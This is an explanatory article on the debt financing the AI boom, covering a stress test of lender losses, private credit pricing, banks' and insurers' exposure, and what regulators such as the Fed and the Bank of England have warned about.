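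AI debt also has fewer independent borrowers. The theory behind mortgage securities was wrong about a national fall in house prices, but one family's missed payment didn't cause the next family to miss one. AI companies pay each other, so trouble at one could spread to another. Sebastian Mallaby, co-host of the Council on Foreign Relations discussion, gave Oracle and OpenAI as an example. He said OpenAI is due to pay Oracle about $60 billion a year from 2027, but its revenue was running at about $40 billion a year when he spoke. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be in trouble too, and Oracle was becoming the largest nonfinancial borrower in the investment-grade bond index.

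Guarantees could spread losses to still more companies. The Fed's November report, as 樊 summarizes it, warned that chip suppliers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them. Suppliers and hyperscalers may therefore be much more exposed to a slump than their balance sheets show. Citigroup's promise to buy back CDO debt was also easy to overlook until the bank had to pay. However, Broadcom and Meta have far more income than AIG had set aside for losses, so they could absorb much larger losses before their guarantees failed.

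The best reasons to expect a different outcome are that the holders have less leverage and more stable funding. An insurer that has sold a 20-year annuity doesn't have to repay the customer tomorrow. Slok said these two differences made him "much, much less worried about the systemic implications." Stable funding also makes secrecy less dangerous. In 2008 lenders who couldn't tell which banks held bad mortgages stopped lending to all of them, but clients who have committed money to a private fund for ten years can't react that way.

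Slok works for Apollo, which gains if people believe him. Apollo led the $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, owns the insurer that bought some of the notes, and raises money for more such loans. But the legal limit on BDCs is easy to check, and his argument about funding doesn't depend on trusting Apollo's judgment of its own loans.

It is still unclear whether the loans are good. Mallaby told Slok that people in the market spend half their time explaining why their own deals are sound and the other half accusing rivals of cutting corners. Slok replied that everything depends on underwriting standards, meaning how carefully a lender checks a loan before making it. He said some data center deals were investment grade and others were junk.

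### Hepp's stress test

The most detailed estimate of who would lose comes from Stefan Hepp, whose count of AI debt was about $1.07 trillion. In his Chicago Booth article, he starts with a sudden change of opinion about AI that takes $10 trillion to $14 trillion off the value of AI-related shares. He then asks how each kind of borrowing would respond:

- **Borrowing secured on shares** reacts first. Lenders check the loan against the value of the shares, and may demand cash when it falls.
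- **Loans secured on chips and other assets** come under pressure when lenders lower their estimate of the collateral and agree to lend less against it.
- **Project loans** suffer if a tenant's credit weakens, a borrower breaks the loan's terms, or a loan falls due and needs refinancing.
- **Bonds of strong companies** mostly lose market value because investors want a wider credit spread. Hepp doesn't expect many of these companies to default.

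He calculates that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of his total for AI debt. These losses would be about 1% or less of the loss on shares, because a company can lose half its market value and still pay its debts. If hyperscalers repaid all their bonds, the losses would fall on the other $545 billion and equal 11% to 26% of it, which would mean a very bad year for those lenders.

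Hepp assumes that most junior debt sits outside the banks. Private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds would lose first and pass the losses on to their clients, mainly pension plans and university endowments. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money, as would, to a lesser extent, individuals who invest in BDCs. Banks, pension funds and traditional insurers hold more of the senior debt, so their permanent losses should be smaller, even if the market value of their holdings falls sharply.

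These losses are small by the standards of 2008. In April 2009, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that financial institutions would write off about $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities. Even if American banks absorbed all $140 billion of Hepp's estimated losses, that would equal about half of the $268 billion they earned in 2024. But early estimates of subprime losses were no larger than Hepp's. His result is reassuring mainly because of who would bear the losses, so his assumption about the junior debt matters more than the total.

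Hepp also expects the losses to come slowly. Lenders can renegotiate private loans out of public view, so investors might see a few years of delayed projects, failed refinancings and gradual cuts to valuations. The delay gives everyone time to raise money, but it can also let lenders put off admitting losses, as Japanese banks did for much of the 1990s while still lending to companies that couldn't repay.

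One limit of the test is that it comes from a single author's working paper. Hepp also calls the fall in share prices an illustration, not a forecast, and gives no probability for it. His figure of $200 billion for private credit is an estimate. If the true figure were $400 billion and lenders lost 26% of the extra $200 billion, the top of his range of losses would rise to about $190 billion. AI debt was also growing fast after he wrote. If it doubled, the same loss rates would produce losses of up to $280 billion.

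In his article, Khaira doesn't count the ordinary mortgages and business loans that would go bad if the fall in share prices caused a recession. He also doesn't consider a default by a hyperscaler. Oracle might default in a severe scenario, though Microsoft won't in any scenario worth planning for.

### Are lenders charging enough?

Losses would be larger than Hepp expects if lenders have systematically underestimated the risk. Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs the investment firm Social Capital and the software company 8090, made that argument during CoreWeave's slump in October 2026. Webindia123's *AI infrastructure financing boom raises risk of private credit bubble* (2026) summarizes his case, which relies on research the BIS published in January. The research found that private loans to AI companies carried an average credit spread of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for other private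 loans.

The extra tenth of a percentage point is $100,000 a year on a $100 million loan. Lenders would lose that extra income if one more borrower in 500 defaulted each year among AI borrowers than among others, and lenders lost half their money on those loans. Palihapitiya suggests that lenders may be underestimating the risk, that shareholders may be overestimating future profits, or both.

Nearly equal average spreads could still include some overpriced loans and some very cheap ones, because a loan to be repaid from a hyperscaler's rent may deserve a lower spread than a loan to an ordinary small company. The figures also predate the autumn of 2026, when lenders started to charge weak AI borrowers a lot more. Palihapitiya himself noted that AI financings were trading at different prices, which suggests that investors weren't treating them all alike.

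By his figures, direct loans to American borrowers rose from $96 billion in 2010 to $2.4 trillion in 2025, and loans to software and technology companies rose from $22 billion to more than $1 trillion. The Anthropic chip deal in June was the largest private credit deal on record, according to the bank UBS. It was bigger than the total of about $23 billion that direct lenders lent that quarter to American companies owned by private equity firms. Lenders have never been through a recession with deals of this size, so they have little history to help them price the loans.

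### The banks behind the private lenders

MoneyWeek's *An AI bust could hit private credit* is skeptical of private credit as an investment. It argues that losses would probably not do much harm to other markets if private credit has really taken lending away from the banks. However, banks also lend to private credit funds, so losses could still reach the banks.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial regulators of the major economies, estimated the global private credit market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites the board's figure of about $220 billion for direct bank credit lines to the sector, including money the funds hadn't yet borrowed. Commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Only part of this credit is connected to AI. If banks financed AI loans in the same proportion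 as the rest of private credit, their share of Hepp's $200 billion, through the funds, would be roughly $20 billion to $70 billion.

Banks would normally lose money on such a credit line only after the fund's clients had lost theirs. But a project's debt figures don't show how much its lenders have themselves borrowed. The earlier $10 billion data center had $6 billion of senior debt, $2 billion of junior debt and $2 billion from its owner. Suppose a private credit fund supplied the junior debt and had borrowed half of that money from a bank. If the lenders can sell the data center for only $7 billion, the fund gets back $1 billion, which goes to the bank, and the fund's clients lose everything. At $6.5 billion, the bank loses half of its loan.

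The fund's leverage in this example is one, the bottom of Slok's range, yet a 35% fall in the data center's value costs the bank $500 million. A real fund holds many loans. This would protect the bank well if only one tenant failed, but much less if demand for AI fell everywhere. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* reports that BIS researchers consider hidden leverage the main reason the AI boom may threaten financial stability more than people had thought.

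The Fed's figure for the banks is much larger. According to EconoTimes, the Fed found that the largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing advanced computing. This figure can't be compared directly with the rough total for all AI debt, which is not much higher, because a bank's exposure to Amazon or an electric utility may have little to do with AI.

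It shows that the banks are closer to the boom than the phrase "private credit" suggests. A loss of 5% on the whole amount would be $50 billion, less than a fifth of what American banks earned in 2024. Such a loss seems unlikely across a group that includes some of the world's safest borrowers. The danger is greater for a bank that has kept too many construction loans, or has promised credit to several developers who all ask for it in the same month.

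Even a bank that has lost no money may refuse to renew a fund's credit line if the value of the fund's loans falls, which leaves the fund with less to lend. A fund with $10 billion of loans and $5 billion of debt reaches the legal borrowing limit for a BDC once its loans lose a quarter of their value. It would have good reason to stop lending before then, so a fall in the value of data centers could make it harder for a manufacturer to replace a loan that is falling due.

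### Insurers and funds with limits on withdrawals

Lending for AI has become a large business for life insurers, which need long-term investments to match their obligations to policyholders. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026), officials at the Bank for International Settlements warned in March that hyperscalers' borrowing through special-purpose vehicles was increasing the exposure of insurers and private credit funds to those companies. Much of that exposure is to Meta or another financially strong tenant, so it is safer than the warning suggests.

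Insurers have less room for losses than most private funds. 樊 reports that the Fed found leverage at the largest life insurers near its historical high. Shaping Tomorrow describes a European Central Bank stress scenario in which disappointing AI revenue causes losses on private credit. Insurers lose around 4% of their total assets in that scenario, and pension funds lose 5% to 6%. An insurer with $100 of assets and $10 of capital would lose $4, or 40% of its capital. Most insurers could survive that, but those with riskier loans might not.

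A failing insurer can face a run, because customers can often cash in a policy early if they pay a penalty. In 1991 California seized Executive Life, which had invested heavily in junk bonds, after many customers cashed in their policies. Some policyholders lost part of their savings, but no banking crisis followed. The risk is greater when one firm owns the insurer and arranges the loans the insurer buys, as Apollo does with Athene, because Athene's customers then rely on Apollo to turn down deals it arranged itself.

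Lending funds that sell shares to individuals have a simpler defense: they can limit withdrawals. Blue Owl did this in April 2026, after investors tried to take more than $5 billion out of two of its largest funds, Quartz (2026) reported. Much of the worry was about loans to software companies, as with Blackstone's BCRED. The Fed noted in November that BDCs were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving them than coming in.

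These limits stop the kind of run that destroyed Bear Stearns, but investors who need cash and can't get it from a fund will sell whatever else they can. Mallaby pointed out that investments unrelated to the original problem then fall too. The fund also pays departing clients with money it might have lent, so a long period of withdrawals would leave fewer lenders to refinance the data center loans due by 2029.

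### Bond indexes, hedge funds and interest rates

Many people own AI debt without having chosen to. The business school IESE estimates that AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the American investment-grade bond market. The Bank of England's figure of 8% covers only the hyperscalers' new bonds, worldwide and in a single year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

An index fund buys bonds in proportion to how much each company has borrowed, so as Oracle borrows more, ordinary savers own more of its debt. If AI bonds fell 10% and nothing else changed, a fund with 15% of its money in them would lose 1.5%. That would be a real loss, but savers have had much larger ones, including in 2022.

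A downgrade would be more disruptive. Oracle's rating is one step above junk, and funds allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell Oracle's if the rating fell further. Bond investors faced a similar situation in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk. The two companies had about $450 billion of debt between them, and the market recovered after a difficult few weeks.

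The closest parallel to Bear Stearns in the 2026 financial system is in the government bond market. Hedge funds buy Treasury bonds and sell futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds later at a set price. The profit on each bond in this "basis trade" is tiny, so the funds borrow heavily to make it worthwhile, largely through repo. Slok said people in such trades held almost 10% of Treasuries, which would be up to about $3 trillion. The Fed found that hedge funds' leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it.

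An AI slump could hurt these hedge funds even if they own no AI debt. Morningstar reported a Bank of England warning that in a severe shock, losses on shares could lead big investors to cut their borrowing in other markets, including government bonds. Borrowing costs could then jump for everyone. The forced unwinding of basis trades helped disrupt the Treasury market in March 2020, and the Fed bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month to steady it.

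AI could also hurt banks by raising interest rates while the boom continues, even if nobody defaults on a data center. The Bank of England thinks the scale of AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. The government's borrowing is probably a bigger cause of high rates than AI is. Higher rates reduce the value of the fixed-rate bonds and mortgages that banks already own, and the Fed still found large losses of this kind in November, although banks' capital was near a record. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after such losses frightened its depositors.

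### When share prices and investment fall together

In December 2025, the economist Mark Zandi warned mostly about this route. He wrote that AI companies' borrowing "won't be their downfall," but that if the companies disappointed investors and their share prices fell, their debts "could quickly become a problem," as quoted by Paoli. He considered the dot-com companies less dangerous because they had raised their money from shareholders.

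He is right about the internet startups but not about the telecom companies of the same period, which borrowed heavily. Still, his warning looks more justified a year later. He expected the ten largest AI companies to issue more than $120 billion of debt in 2025, and borrowing rose sharply in 2026.

The fall in share prices that Hepp describes would be large enough to cause a recession by itself. Economists often estimate that households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. If American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion less a year, or roughly 1% of GDP. The effect in the United States would be somewhat smaller because foreign investors own many of these shares, but a $14 trillion fall would make it larger again.

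Investment would drop too. Slok puts data center construction at about 1% of American GDP and says forecasters expect it to peak at about 3%. Spending on fiber-optic networks rose only from about 0.5% to 1.2% of GDP over several years, and its decline contributed to a mild recession in 2001. If data center spending reached 3% and then fell back to 1%, the drop would be nearly three times as large. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of the drop, since many of the chips are imported.

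In a recession, banks would lose money on car loans and credit cards as people lost their jobs and missed payments. Banks hold far more of these ordinary loans than AI debt. But they have more capital than in 2008, and household debt is low relative to the economy by historical standards, so a mild recession shouldn't endanger them. The main danger is that a recession would come just as funds were cutting their lending and hedge funds were selling Treasuries.

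Slok also sees a danger if AI succeeds too quickly. If it raised unemployment to 10% or 20%, he said, lenders of every kind would suffer. People who lost their jobs to AI might default on their mortgages even while data centers had plenty of paying customers.

Markets had a partial test in November 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology stocks, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, about a third of the fall Hepp imagined. The fall was much faster than most credit losses would be. Some hedge funds made it worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets, and prices partly recovered. The episode supports Khaira's view that the system can withstand a shock, though investors who expect a quick recovery behave differently from those who have been losing money for a year.

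### How worried are the regulators?

By late November 2026, none of the main public bodies had forecast a repeat of 2008, but they were more worried about the connections between AI companies and their lenders than Khaira seemed to be. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England judged the British financial system resilient, but called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to another. According to EconoTimes, the Bank saw credit spreads widening among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

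Shaping Tomorrow reports that the IMF flagged circular financing in April. This includes the "roundtrip" investments that worry the investor Alex Davis, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. The BIS found that insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had become more expensive, especially for lower-rated companies.

Respondents to the Fed's survey of risks to the financial system mentioned AI more often than anything else. Their answers covered high share prices, complicated financing and cyberattacks that use AI. They thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most damage.

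Regulators can measure banks much better than they can measure the lenders around them. After 2008, governments promised to map the financial system to spot dangerous concentrations early, and the United States created an office in the Treasury to do this. Mallaby says governments have kept none of that promise.
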